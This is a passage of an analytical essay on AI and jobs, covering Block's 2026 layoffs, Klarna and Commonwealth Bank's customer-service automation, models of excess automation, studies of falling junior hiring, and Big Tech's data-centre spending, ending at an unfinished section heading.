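On 26 February 2026 Block, which owns the payment services Square and Cash App, announced that it would cut its staff from more than 10,000 people to just under 6,000. In Block's *Q4 2025 Shareholder Letter*, its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, wrote that a much smaller team using the company's AI tools could "do more and do it better". He also forecast that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year. Judging by McKinsey's survey, few had done so by that summer, so the forecast will probably be wrong unless that changes quickly before February 2027.

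Block had some evidence that AI had made its staff more productive. They had used an AI agent called goose for about 18 months, and finance chief Amrita Ahuja told Fortune (2026) that output per engineer had risen by 40 per cent since September. With that gain, the same work would need about 71 per cent (1/1.4) of the engineers. Block kept about 60 per cent of its whole workforce, which included people in jobs the figure did not cover. To maintain its earlier output, the remaining employees would have to produce about 67 per cent more on average. The cut therefore went well beyond the gain Ahuja cited, and the rest depended on what Dorsey expected the tools to do next.

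Block's shares rose more than 20 per cent before the market opened the next day, according to Fortune (2026). Block had also raised its 2026 profit forecast in the letter, so the rise does not show what investors thought of the cuts alone.

By May, the average engineer was making more than 2.5 times as many changes to live code as in January, according to Block's *Form 8-K* (2026). AI was making 15 per cent of the changes almost by itself, with a person giving final approval. Block also reported fewer failures after code changes, which is some reassurance about quality. However, the studies of software developers found that code changes are a poor measure of finished work, and the average would have risen anyway if Block had dismissed the engineers who made the fewest changes.

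Block's results have been strong since the cuts. In the third quarter of 2026, gross profit was 22 per cent higher than a year earlier, and adjusted operating profit rose by 92 per cent to $923m. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Block (XYZ) Q3 2026* (2026) attributes almost all of the rise in operating profit to Cash App's lending, which probably understates the effect of the layoffs. Block expects the layoffs to save $800m to $900m a year, or roughly $210m a quarter, which would be nearly half of the $443m increase. At that rate, the savings would cover the $495m cost of the restructuring in about seven months.

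Dismissing staff saves their wages whether or not AI takes over their work, so the savings don't show that Dorsey was right about AI. The business's continued growth after the cuts is better evidence, but gross profit was already growing by 24 per cent in the last quarter before the cuts. Existing payment and lending products can also keep earning for some time even if a company has too few staff to improve them.

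The shares rose another 15.3 per cent on 4 November, to $87.63, as SmartArena's *Block* (2026) records. That day, Block told more employees they were losing their jobs, mainly in customer operations, risk operations and training content. Dorsey had justified the size of the February cut partly by arguing that repeated rounds of layoffs destroy morale and trust. The new notice mentioned "better tools" for routine tasks but not AI, according to Baller Alert's *Block Layoffs Continue as Jack Dorsey Cuts Jobs Again*, which relies on documents Business Insider obtained.

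Block now also has a commercial reason to promote its account of events. It has begun selling its internal AI tools to other companies under the name Builderlab, as 商傳媒's *金融科技巨頭單季毛利衝 32 億美元 多西推企業 AI 搶市* (2026) reports.

### Klarna and Commonwealth Bank of Australia

Klarna, a Swedish payments and lending company, started with more direct evidence. In February 2024 it announced that an assistant built with OpenAI had handled two-thirds of its customer-service chats in its first month, which it compared to the work of 700 full-time agents. It said customers were as satisfied as with human agents and got their problems solved much faster. Klarna had already largely stopped hiring, and its workforce fell from about 5,500 at the end of 2022 to about 3,400 two years later, mostly because it did not replace people who left. The assistant cannot have caused all of this decline, since many of Klarna's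 customer-service agents worked for outside contractors.

In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said the company had given too much weight to cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human. The recruitment started as a small pilot and Klarna kept expanding its use of AI, although commentators often call the change a reversal. By that November Klarna said the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents, and its own workforce had fallen to about 2,900. The market's reaction to the assistant's announcement can't be measured because Klarna was still private at the time. It listed its shares at $40 in September 2025, and they were trading below that by the end of the year, but a lender's share price depends on more than its customer service.

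In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would abolish 45 customer-service jobs after introducing an AI system that answered phone calls. The bank said the system had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal and said that calls were in fact increasing, and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. In August the bank apologised, admitted that it had not properly assessed whether it still needed the jobs, and let the employees stay.

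Even if the bank's figure was right, the arithmetic should have raised doubts about the cut. Forty-five people working 38 hours a week provide 1,710 hours, so 2,000 fewer calls would free that much time only if each call took about 51 minutes. The cut was too small to affect the share price of Australia's largest bank. The mistake did not deter the bank from pursuing AI, and it announced a partnership with OpenAI the same month. The bank found its mistake within weeks because a union could challenge its numbers. At Block, no outsider has had a comparable opportunity to check whether the remaining staff can do the work.

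It is hard to say how common such reversals are. In a Careerminds survey cited by HCAMag, 35.6 per cent of employers that had cut jobs because of AI said they had already rehired for more than half of them. Careerminds helps companies manage layoffs, and employers may have counted new jobs that differed from the old ones. The research firm Gartner predicts that half of the companies that cut customer-service staff because of AI will rehire for similar work by 2027. Like Dorsey's prediction, this forecast is not evidence of how the layoffs turned out.

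### Is AI a pretext for ordinary cost-cutting?

Companies have an incentive to blame AI for layoffs they would have made anyway. *AI layoffs are looking more and more like corporate fiction* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the consultancy Oxford Economics suspects some companies of presenting layoffs caused by past over-hiring as good news for investors. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, also thinks some companies engage in this "AI washing", although he believes AI is displacing some workers too.

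The recruiting firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas tracks announced American job cuts and the reasons employers give for them. In the first 11 months of 2025, employers attributed almost 55,000 cuts to AI, or 4.5 per cent of the total, and 245,000 to market and economic conditions. *AI isn't paying off in the way companies think* (Angelo, 2026) reports that employers attributed another 49,135 cuts to AI in the first four months of 2026. The monthly average for cuts attributed to AI thus rose from about 5,000 to more than 12,000.

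Those numbers would rise whether AI were replacing more people or employers had found it a more convenient excuse, so they cannot be used to tell which is happening. They also exclude jobs that disappear when a firm leaves a vacancy unfilled.

Oxford Economics argues that if AI were already replacing workers on a large scale, productivity growth should be accelerating, and it generally isn't. This is a good argument against large-scale replacement, but it is little help in judging whether individual companies are telling the truth, because the 55,000 cuts were about 0.03 per cent of American jobs, far too few to show up in national productivity.

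Peter Cappelli, a management professor at the Wharton School, advises people to read past the headline of a layoff announcement, because the company often says only that it expects AI to cover the work. "They're just hoping," he told Fortune. He thinks companies say this because investors want to hear it, though they may also believe it. Chief executives are under pressure to act on such forecasts. Work Forward cites a survey by the consultancy BCG in which half of 604 chief executives thought their own jobs depended on getting AI right by 2026.

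Companies can also cut jobs because of AI without using it to do the work. Microsoft and Meta have said they needed to reduce headcount to free up cash while they spend heavily on AI infrastructure. In such cases AI is a real cause of the layoffs rather than a pretext. The company is betting that its spending will pay off, but it need not believe that software can do the jobs it is cutting.

Over-hiring clearly explains part of the job cuts at Block. The company had 13,000 employees in late 2023, when Dorsey admitted that it had grown much faster than its business. It had already cut about 1,000 jobs in January 2024 and 931 in March 2025. Bloomberg's *Jack Dorsey’s Block Slashes Nearly Half Its Staff in AI Bet* (2026) notes that the restructuring had been under way since 2024 while the share price lagged. In December, Qué!'s *Jack Dorsey despidos* (2026) reported that Dorsey had attributed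 the 4,000 layoffs to a chain of command that slowed information, which could be a reason to have fewer managers with or without AI.

But Block's February cut was about four times as large as either of the earlier ones, and the company had built and used its own AI tools. Over-hiring made it easier to cut staff, and Dorsey probably believed that AI would let him cut many more. Nobody outside the company can say how many of the 4,000 job cuts were due to each cause, and Dorsey may not know either.

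### Do the cuts pay?

In late 2025, Gartner surveyed 350 executives at companies with annual revenue of at least $1bn. Of the companies that had tried AI or other autonomous technology, 80 per cent had reduced their workforce, typically by between 1 and 15 per cent (CIO, 2026). Companies that reported high returns on the technology had made cuts at almost the same rate as those that reported low or negative returns.

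The 80 per cent figure counts companies that reduced staff after starting an automation project, whatever the cause, and Gartner's *Forget Layoffs* itself describes reductions specifically due to AI as "elusive". The lack of a correlation also does not prove that the layoffs failed. A company could save money by dismissing people and still get nothing from its software. Executives were also judging their own projects, often before the results were complete. But the survey undermines the assumption that companies cut staff because their AI is working, since companies with disappointing AI cut just as often.

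One explanation for the weak returns, according to Gartner's page, is that teams using AI save about five hours per person per week but spend most of that time on low-value work. As with the British civil servants who used Copilot, a firm has to reorganise the work before it can manage with fewer people.

*90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (Ma, 2026) describes a study of hundreds of announcements of AI investments and layoffs by listed American companies over five years. The average share-price reaction to AI-related layoffs was close to zero, and more than half of the reactions were negative or close to zero. Block's share-price jump was therefore exceptional, and other executives have little reason to expect the same reward. Layoffs may also make the remaining staff less willing to use AI.

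Ma and colleagues also analysed millions of employee reviews on Glassdoor. Employees' comments about AI became much more negative after their company announced AI-related layoffs. Companies where employees felt better about AI tended to be more productive, but managers' optimism about AI, measured in about 10,000 transcripts of investor calls, had no significant relationship with productivity.

Ma concludes that layoffs in the name of AI defeat their own purpose. The evidence that sentiment drops after layoffs is fairly convincing, because the researchers could compare comments from before and after an announcement. The evidence that sentiment affects productivity is weaker, because employees may like AI better at companies that were already well run or where the tools happen to work, and the people who post reviews are not a random sample of staff.

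### Why competing firms may automate too much

A staff cut that is profitable for one company can still harm others, because dismissed workers are also customers. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) modeled this effect mathematically in *The AI Layoff Trap* and concluded that competing firms will automate more than is good for them as a group.

In one model, an industry has *N* identical firms, each deciding what share *a* of its tasks to give to AI. Each automated task saves the firm *s*, the worker's wage *w* minus the cost of the AI. Firms automate the easiest tasks first, so each further task is harder to automate, and integration costs a firm *ka*²/2 for each task it started with, where *k* measures the difficulty. Displaced workers spend less, so the industry loses *d* in sales for each automated task. Since the firms share the market equally, the firm that automates a task bears only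 *d*/*N* of that loss, and its competitors bear the rest.

For each task a firm started with, its own automation changes its profit by

*sa* − (*d*/*N*)*a* − *ka*²/2.

Its competitors' automation also reduces its sales, but by an amount that it cannot affect. The firm keeps automating until one more task would add nothing to its profit, which happens when *s* − *d*/*N* − *ka* = 0. It therefore chooses

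*a* = (*s* − *d*/*N*)/*k*.

If all the firms chose a common rate to maximise their combined profit, they would count the whole loss *d* and set the rate at (*s* − *d*)/*k*. Competing firms exceed this rate by *d*(1 − 1/*N*)/*k*, which is zero for a monopolist and grows with the number of competitors.

In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's example, AI costs 30 per cent of a worker's wage, *w*, so the saving per task, *s*, is 0.70*w*. Workers spend half their income on the industry's products, and displaced workers recover 30 per cent of their lost wages from new jobs or benefits. The lost sales per task, *d*, are 0.5 × 0.70*w* = 0.35*w*. With a very large number of firms, each firm's share of that loss, *d*/*N*, is almost zero, and each automates at a rate of 0.70*w*/*k*. The best rate for the firms jointly is (0.70*w* − 0.35*w*)/*k* = 0.35*w*/*k*, half as much.

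If *k* equals *w*, the firms automate 70 per cent of their tasks, although 35 per cent would be best for them. Each firm would gain about 0.06*w* per original task at 35 per cent. At 70 per cent, lost sales and integration costs use up the entire saving, so the firms earn the same profit as before, having dismissed 70 per cent of their workers. If there were only two firms, they would automate 52.5 per cent of their tasks.

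Knowing this doesn't help an individual firm. Its best rate of automation is the same whatever its competitors do, so it would gain by breaking any promise to automate less. A universal basic income or a tax on profits would not change its choice, because neither alters what a firm gains from automating one more task. A tax of *d*(1 − 1/*N*) on each automated task would change it, because the firm would have to pay for the sales its competitors lose.

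The example overstates the problem for most single industries. Block's former employees don't spend half their income on payment services, so the model is more plausible for many industries automating at once. Its basic version also assumes that the firms' owners spend none of their profits on the industry's products. The result depends on what workers earn after losing their jobs. If they all found equally well-paid work, *d* would be zero and competition would cause no excess automation. If the new jobs paid more, firms would automate too little.

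The model also assumes that AI works. Each automated task produces as much as a worker did, and every firm knows in advance how much it will save and how much demand the industry will lose. Commonwealth Bank did not know even how many calls its system would take over. It is simple to add such a mistake to the model. If firms believe the saving is *s* + *e* when it is really *s*, they automate at (*s* + *e* − *d*/*N*)/*k*, and their excess over the joint optimum becomes

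[*d*(1 − 1/*N*) + *e*]/*k*.

Suppose checking and correcting the AI's work raises its true cost to 50 per cent of the wage, making the true saving 0.50*w*, but firms still believe it costs 30 per cent. Hidden costs are plausible because one in five respondents to a survey by Tinkoff and colleagues said running costs had limited their organisation's use of AI. With *k* equal to *w* and many firms, the joint optimum falls to 15 per cent of tasks, and well-informed competitors would automate 50 per cent. The misinformed firms still automate 70 per cent, and each loses 0.14*w* per original task compared with not automating at all.

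The two causes of excess automation need different remedies. A monopolist can overestimate the saving as easily as a competitor can, and a tax that covers only the lost sales would not correct that error. A trial before the cut could correct it. A firm that discovers the error later can rehire, but it won't recover what it spent on integration. A trial would not stop firms from taking sales from one another, so well-informed firms would still automate too much. If every firm underestimated the saving by exactly *d*(1 − 1/*N*), they would all stop at the joint optimum and earn more than if they had known the true saving.

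## Entry-level hiring and the choice of what to study

Layoffs like Block's make the news, but companies do not announce the vacancies they decide not to advertise. The people who miss out are mostly young, because new graduates need a vacancy to get started, while established employees already have jobs. Junior hiring in the United States has been weak since 2022, and economists disagree about how much of this is due to AI.

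### Four explanations for fewer junior jobs

Employers may want fewer juniors because AI already does some of their work, or because managers expect it soon will. Other possible causes are the steep rise in interest rates that the US Federal Reserve began in March 2022 and overhiring by many companies between 2020 and 2022. Each cause would produce a different pattern.

| Explanation | When junior hiring should fall | Where it should fall most |
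|---|---|---|
| AI in use | After a firm adopts the software | In jobs whose tasks the software does |
| AI expected | When managers come to believe the forecasts, perhaps before their firm uses AI | In jobs they expect AI to do |
| Interest rates | From spring 2022, easing after rates fall | In industries sensitive to borrowing costs, for senior as well as junior posts |
| Earlier over-hiring | From 2022, ending once staff numbers are back to normal | At firms that had grown fastest |

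The effects of using AI and of expecting it are the hardest to tell apart, because both reduce hiring for the same jobs. Separating them requires knowing when each firm started using AI and what its managers believed. Most studies have neither and instead rank occupations by their *exposure* to AI. In the most common ranking, a task counts fully if a language model alone could at least halve the time it takes, and counts half if the model would need extra software to do so. If the model alone could halve the time for three of an occupation's ten tasks, and could do the same for another four with extra software, the occupation scores 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.5. The score measures what AI could do, whether or not any employer uses it. A fall in hiring for exposed jobs is therefore equally consistent with employers anticipating AI and with AI already doing the work.

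### Young workers in the payroll records

The best-known evidence for an AI effect comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), which uses records from the payroll company ADP. After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 16 per cent relative to less exposed occupations.

The gap grew from 15 per cent in June 2025 to 19 per cent in June 2026 on the same measure, according to an August 2026 update, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026). The original 16 per cent is not comparable because it allowed for changes in each firm's overall hiring. Only about half of the gap consists of lost jobs. Young workers' employment fell by 11 per cent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and rose by 10 per cent in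 the other three, which is a relative fall of 19 per cent (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81).

Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Young workers have lost ground mainly because firms hired fewer of them, with little change in how many left. Their employment fell in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, but was flat or rising where people use it more as an aid. The gap remains when the researchers leave out technology firms or allow for interest rates and remote work. Over-hiring does not fully explain it either, because young workers in exposed jobs had returned to roughly their pre-pandemic position by November 2022 and have since fallen below it.

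Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused these patterns. The gap shrinks when they account for education, part of it emerged before generative AI was widely used, and it is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys. Estimates that account for each firm's overall hiring have also become more sensitive to the choice of method.

A broader estimate covers white-collar workers of all ages. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports a November 2026 calculation by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and the campaign group RAISE US. They calculated that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have had if growth had continued at its 2005 to 2019 rate. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The other 800,000 missing jobs are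 ones that continued growth would have added, so their number depends on the assumed trend. If growth since 2019 would have been a quarter of a percentage point a year slower anyway, perhaps because the population is ageing, the total shortfall drops to about 900,000.

The report's figures on job advertisements relate more directly to AI. In the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of advertisements in industries that use AI widely was 3 to 8 per cent below its 2021–2026 average, while the share in the economy as a whole hardly changed. But the researchers caution that interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the jobs gap.

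### Postings fell before ChatGPT

*Looking for the Ladder* (Iscenko and Curto Millet, 2026) treats rising interest rates as the most likely cause of the fall in job postings. Postings for the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022, just as rates began to rise and more than six months before ChatGPT appeared. About 38 per cent of workers in those occupations are in information, finance and professional services, which are sensitive to borrowing costs, compared with under 2 per cent in the least exposed fifth.

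Both economists work for Google, which has an interest in showing that AI is not to blame. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York similarly concluded, in Liberty Street Economics' *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?* (2026), that AI might be contributing to the slowdown in hiring but was not its main cause. They used job advertisements from the same supplier but measured exposure to AI differently, based partly on how people actually use it. The gap in postings between more and less exposed occupations opened before 2022 and stabilised after 2023. Within exposed occupations, postings for junior and senior roles moved roughly in parallel.

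A general slowdown in hiring can reduce the number of young workers without reducing the number of older ones. Iscenko and Curto Millet imagine an occupation that has equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65 and neither hires nor dismisses anyone for a year. The 22-year-olds turn 23 and no one replaces them, so the group aged 22 to 25 shrinks by a quarter. Older groups stay the same size because younger colleagues age into them.

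The same reasoning can explain why the gap in employment has widened while the gap in postings has stayed stable. Suppose that from 2022 onwards the occupation hires a fifth fewer 22-year-olds each year than it did before. Its youngest group will be 5 per cent smaller after one year, 10 per cent smaller after two and 20 per cent smaller after four, and then it will stop shrinking. That the payroll gap grew up to mid-2026 is therefore weak evidence that AI's effect is increasing. If the gap keeps widening for several more years, a single drop in hiring in 2022 will no longer explain it.

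Iscenko and Curto Millet also argue that AI cannot have replaced junior staff so fast. For software engineers and customer service workers, almost half of the fall in young people's employment had happened by June 2023, before a business version of ChatGPT was on sale. This is a strong argument that the use of AI did not cause the fall, but a weaker argument against expectations of AI as the cause, because a manager can freeze hiring before adopting AI, and Krishna was already talking about a pause at IBM in May 2023. But forecasts inspired by ChatGPT cannot explain why postings started to fall in spring 2022, before ChatGPT was released.

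Newer public data make the pattern look less unusual. Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, compared young workers with older ones, and exposed industries with others. By this measure, employment of 22- to 24-year-olds in exposed industries had fallen by about 16 per cent by the end of 2025. The same calculation gives 15 per cent for the 2001 recession and its aftermath and 18 per cent for the 2008–09 recession, both before generative AI existed. But exposed industries also cut older workers in those years, whereas recently they have kept them, and this time there was no recession. A separate household survey, with data to September 2026, shows a fall of 12 per cent by one method and, by another, a fall of 2 per cent, which is indistinguishable from zero.

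AI therefore probably did not start the decline in junior hiring but may have prolonged it. Statistics on whole occupations are unlikely to show by how much.

### What changed when firms could buy Copilot

Comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't can also mislead. Firms that later bought GitHub Copilot, an AI assistant that suggests code, had expanded unusually fast in 2021. Relative to other firms, their technical hiring fell by 10 per cent after ChatGPT's release, while their technical headcount rose by 6.7 per cent. A researcher could therefore use the same comparison to argue either that AI destroys jobs or that it creates them.

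*AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (Raymond and Dillon, 2026) avoids this problem by studying 5,414 large firms that already stored their code on GitHub. A large company cannot adopt new software until its lawyers, security staff and purchasing department approve it, and those people already meet when the company's GitHub contract comes up for review. GitHub had scheduled the reviews before it launched the business version of Copilot in January 2023. A firm with a February review therefore had an easy opportunity to buy Copilot months before a similar firm with a November review, for reasons unrelated to its hiring plans.

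A year after their review, firms were 19 percentage points more likely to have adopted Copilot than firms still waiting for theirs. They were hiring 7.6 per cent fewer technical workers a month, but the number leaving did not change significantly. Four quarters after the review, they had 14 per cent fewer open technical postings. Vacancies took no longer to fill, so the firms apparently wanted fewer workers and were not just struggling to find them.

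Those figures measure the effect of having a review, which did not lead most firms to adopt Copilot. To estimate the effect of adoption, Raymond and Dillon divided the change in log hiring by the change in adoption. This gives −0.079 / 0.193 ≈ −0.41, or a fall of about 34 per cent in monthly hiring. Their quarterly estimate is a 29 per cent fall, with a plausible range from a 61 per cent fall to a 9 per cent rise. The evidence that reviews reduced hiring is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular estimate of Copilot's effect.

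The division is valid only if reviews affected hiring solely through Copilot. Two checks support this assumption. Reviews held before Copilot went on sale had no effect on technical hiring, and later ones did not reduce the hiring of accountants, whereas a general budget cut would have. The pattern across jobs also fits an AI effect, since adoption cut the hiring of junior software engineers by roughly 40 per cent but had no clear effect on experienced engineers or on juniors whose jobs involved less coding.

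Hiring can fall by a third without a large improvement in productivity. The average firm in the study hired about a quarter of its technical workforce each year, so it could cut hiring by a third for a year by deciding that it needed 9 per cent fewer people. Earlier company trials of similar tools had found productivity gains larger than that.

Raymond and Dillon cannot say whether managers were responding to gains they had seen or gains they expected, because people hire for future work. Hiring began to fall about five months after the review, as firms were rolling out the software. Managers relying only on forecasts could have acted sooner, but few firms can have measured Copilot's effect properly in five months, so managers were probably combining early impressions with predictions.

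The method also misses any effect of expectations that all firms shared. Firms waiting for a review read the same forecasts as firms that had already had one, so if both groups cut junior hiring because of those forecasts, comparing them would not show the effect. Between 2022 and 2024, average technical hiring across the sample fell by 29 per cent. Copilot accounts for 10, 19 or 51 per cent of that fall, depending on how widely the estimated effect applies. Shared expectations of AI could explain some of the rest, as could interest rates, over-hiring and changes in the taxation of software research.

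These figures also do not apply to the whole economy, since a graduate turned away by one firm may find work at another. *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* (Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2025) covers earlier forms of AI, from 2010 to 2023, and finds that growth at firms adopting AI largely offset the weaker demand for occupations exposed to it.

### Changing employers' minds about automation

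One experiment isolated the effect of beliefs by changing them. Brüll, Mäurer and Rostam-Afschar (2025), in *Beliefs about Bots*, surveyed German tax advisers, most of them running small firms, and asked what share of the core work in four tax occupations could already be automated. They then showed a random three-quarters of the respondents some or all of a government research institute's estimates. These were much higher than most advisers had guessed, at 100 per cent for tax clerks and 62 per cent for tax advisers. The estimates were of what technology could do, which no one had demonstrated in the firms concerned.

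Advisers who saw all four estimates raised their own by 9 to 13 percentage points, depending on the occupation. A change in belief of that size raised the share planning to adopt AI by 9.4 points, from about 71 per cent, and expected profit growth by 2.6 points. It did not change their plans for hiring or dismissals. There was also no effect on whether firms had posted a vacancy, according to a national database of job advertisements from April to August 2025.

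That last result is less conclusive than it sounds. Only 1.3 per cent of firms posted a vacancy at all, and the plausible range for the effect runs from 0.19 points lower to 0.50 points higher. A fall of 14 per cent, like the one in postings after Copilot reviews, would be about 0.18 points, which is just inside that range. (The comparison is rough, because the Copilot study counted open postings and this one counted firms with any.)

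German tax firms also had unusually little reason to stop hiring. In 2023 there were more than 3.5 vacancies for every unemployed tax clerk, and official fee schedules set many of the firms' prices. An adviser who came to believe that software could do a clerk's work might therefore buy it to serve more clients with her existing staff. The experiment shows that higher expectations of AI need not reduce hiring, at least within a few months and where workers are scarce. It provides little evidence about how those expectations would affect hiring at an American software company with hundreds of applicants for each post.

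Other German employers do expect to hire fewer juniors. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (Rost and Stephany, 2026) reports a mid-2026 survey of 1,435 firms in information services and manufacturing on how the availability of AI would affect their hiring over the next two years. Among firms that needed entry-level staff, 31.3 per cent expected to hire fewer, 5.5 per cent expected to hire more and 63 per cent expected no effect. For experienced staff, 24.9 per cent expected to hire fewer and 10.1 per cent more. Managers thus expected AI to reduce demand at both levels, whereas the researchers had predicted that it would increase demand for experienced staff.

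As with layoffs, firms may sometimes use AI as a pretext for hiring fewer juniors. Of firms whose revenue was falling and likely to fall further, 41.9 per cent expected to hire fewer juniors because of AI, compared with 28.5 per cent of firms with mixed or steady revenue. But the share was also about 40 per cent among firms with growing revenue, so weak business cannot be the whole explanation.

The percentages are shares of firms, not of jobs, and large firms were over-represented. They are also forecasts. McKinsey's respondents were far more likely to predict AI-related cuts than to report them a year later, so the German figure may also prove too high.

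In the same survey, Rost and Stephany randomly varied the tasks that managers imagined assigning. Managers were less willing, by about half a point on a five-point scale, to use AI instead of a new junior employee when the tasks required judgement and knowledge of the context. This suggests that an employer could keep entry-level jobs by changing the tasks involved, as IBM said it had done.

### The delayed cost of not training juniors

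Entry-level jobs also produce the next generation of experienced staff. *Entry-level jobs were actually secret apprenticeships all along* (Harker, 2026) argues that AI has cut the routine work that subsidized juniors' training while they learned.

Suppose a junior engineer costs $80,000 a year in salary and supervision and does routine work worth $70,000. Training her for three years costs the employer $30,000. Afterwards she is worth $25,000 a year more than her salary, so the employer recovers its money if she stays for just over a year. If AI can then do the routine work for $20,000, the junior's work is worth no more than that to the employer, and the cost of training her rises to $60,000 a year, or $180,000 in total. She would have to stay for more than seven years after her training for the employer to recover that money, and a competitor could hire her away at any time.

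If her experience remains valuable for 20 years, it is worth $500,000 to all her employers combined, far more than the cost of training her. But each firm would prefer that another firm pay for the training. As with the lost sales in Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model, firms can all end up worse off even when each makes a sensible decision for itself.

The return on training also depends on what AI will be able to do later. If AI learns to do experienced engineers' work as well, the $180,000 spent on training is wasted. Ignoring interest, employers as a group should pay for the training if the probability that the engineer's experience will keep its value is above 180/500, or 0.36. Stopping junior training therefore makes sense for an employer who is confident enough that AI will soon match senior engineers, but not for one who expects AI to remain limited to routine work.

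A firm that stops hiring juniors in 2026 saves money on training immediately and still has its experienced staff in 2027. The shortage appears years later, when those people leave and nobody is ready to replace them. Raymond and Dillon raise the possibility of such a bottleneck, but their data end in June 2025, too early to show one. They did find that, after contract reviews, firms hiring experienced software engineers chose people with about 1.3 more years of potential experience than before. If many firms do this while hiring fewer beginners, they will be competing for a group that they are doing less to replenish.

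### Choosing a subject

Students have to forecast further ahead than most employers. Someone who starts a four-year computer science degree in autumn 2026 will be looking for work in 2030, but can see only today's vacancies and predictions. If many students avoid a subject at once, graduates will be scarce four years later, and the high salaries that follow may then attract too many students. Economists call this a *cobweb cycle*. Students can turn away from a subject without any forecasts about AI, as American students did from computer science for several years after the dot-com crash of 2000.

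That history makes enrolment figures hard to interpret. A fall in computer science enrolment would not prove that students believed AI would take programmers' jobs, because they would also be reacting to the hiring slump that began in 2022. A fall in enrolment in AI-exposed subjects whose graduates were still finding work easily would be better evidence that forecasts had deterred students, as Hinton's forecast deterred some would-be radiologists.

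Advice and information can change people's plans. Brüll and colleagues cite a German experiment in which disadvantaged teenagers with mentors tended to aspire to jobs at lower risk of automation, and another in which workers became more willing to retrain after learning how far their jobs could be automated. But people who change their plans may not go on to enrol in training, and advice based on estimates of automation risk can mislead them if the estimates are wrong.

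The hiring studies offer little support for avoiding computing altogether. Among firms that bought Copilot because of a review, the share of junior technical hires going into coding-heavy jobs fell from 72 to an estimated 52 per cent, but junior hiring for jobs such as systems and infrastructure engineering did not fall detectably. Payroll records show a similar divide. Young people lost ground in occupations that rely on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, while experienced workers gained in those that rely on knowledge from practice. This is a problem for students because a degree mainly provides the first kind of knowledge, and a junior job is the usual way to get the second.

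Graduates' advantage in finding work was shrinking long before concerns about AI. Research by the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, summarised by All4Ed (2026), found that the unemployment gap between young Americans with degrees and those with only a high-school education is the smallest since the late 1970s, mainly because graduates have been finding jobs more slowly for decades. Still, when Iscenko and Curto Millet wrote in January 2026, unemployment was 4.8 per cent among recent graduates and 7.4 per cent among all young workers of the same age. A school-leaver who skips university because AI might take graduate jobs would immediately enter the weaker of those two job markets.

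## Data centres built for forecast demand

The largest technology companies are betting hundreds of billions of dollars on a forecast about AI. Fitzgerald (2026) reports in *Follow the CAPEX* that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent more than $210bn on buildings and equipment in the third quarter of 2026, 84 per cent more than a year earlier. The four companies expect to spend $720bn to $740bn for the full year, most of it on data centres and the computers inside them, and Fitzgerald thinks $1 trillion is likely in 2027.

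Technology executives say that customers already want more computing than they can get. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, told analysts in October that "we still have demand that exceeds supply", as Chittum (2026) reports in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*. Executives also use forecasts to justify building data centres. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, believes its cloud division can grow by more than 40 per cent in both 2027 and 2028. Meta says its Muse models are expensive to run now, but expects to make them more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year.

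### Measured demand and forecast demand

Some of the demand already shows in sales. Google's cloud revenue more than doubled in the third quarter, and revenue at Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, grew by 48 per cent. *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts OpenAI and Anthropic's combined *run rate* (recent revenue extrapolated to a full year) at $30bn at the start of 2026 and $105bn by August. OpenAI's run rate alone was close to $70bn by late September, according to *Scoop* (Mills, 2026).

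Run rates are higher than actual revenue when sales are growing fast. Anthropic's run rate was $81bn at the end of October, but it took in $33.2bn in the first nine months of the year, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). The sales of AI developers and cloud companies also overlap, because developers rent much of their computing from the cloud companies.

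Some of cloud companies' current sales come from customers who are buying computing in anticipation of later demand. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent $2.4bn on serving its customers and $9.7bn on computing and infrastructure for developing future models. Four-fifths of that spending was therefore in anticipation of later sales, but a cloud company would count everything Anthropic paid it as current revenue.

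By the end of September Anthropic had committed to $900.9bn of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. Some agreements require payment even if it uses less capacity, while many of its customers can leave with little or no notice. About $451.6bn falls due before the end of 2030, an average of $106bn a year. That average is 31 per cent above October's run rate, a modest rise for a company whose first-half revenue was 14 times that of a year earlier, though Anthropic also has other costs. It has $131bn on hand, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, enough to cover nearly two years of commitments at the rate due over the next 12 months.

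Whether customers will keep spending is less certain. In June, Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) described businesses objecting to the cost of AI and quoted an executive who thought they were increasingly likely to switch to cheaper models. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, by Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), found that most firms still use AI lightly or not at all. This could mean that AI use has room to grow, or that most firms have little use for it.

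### Why builders cannot wait for customers

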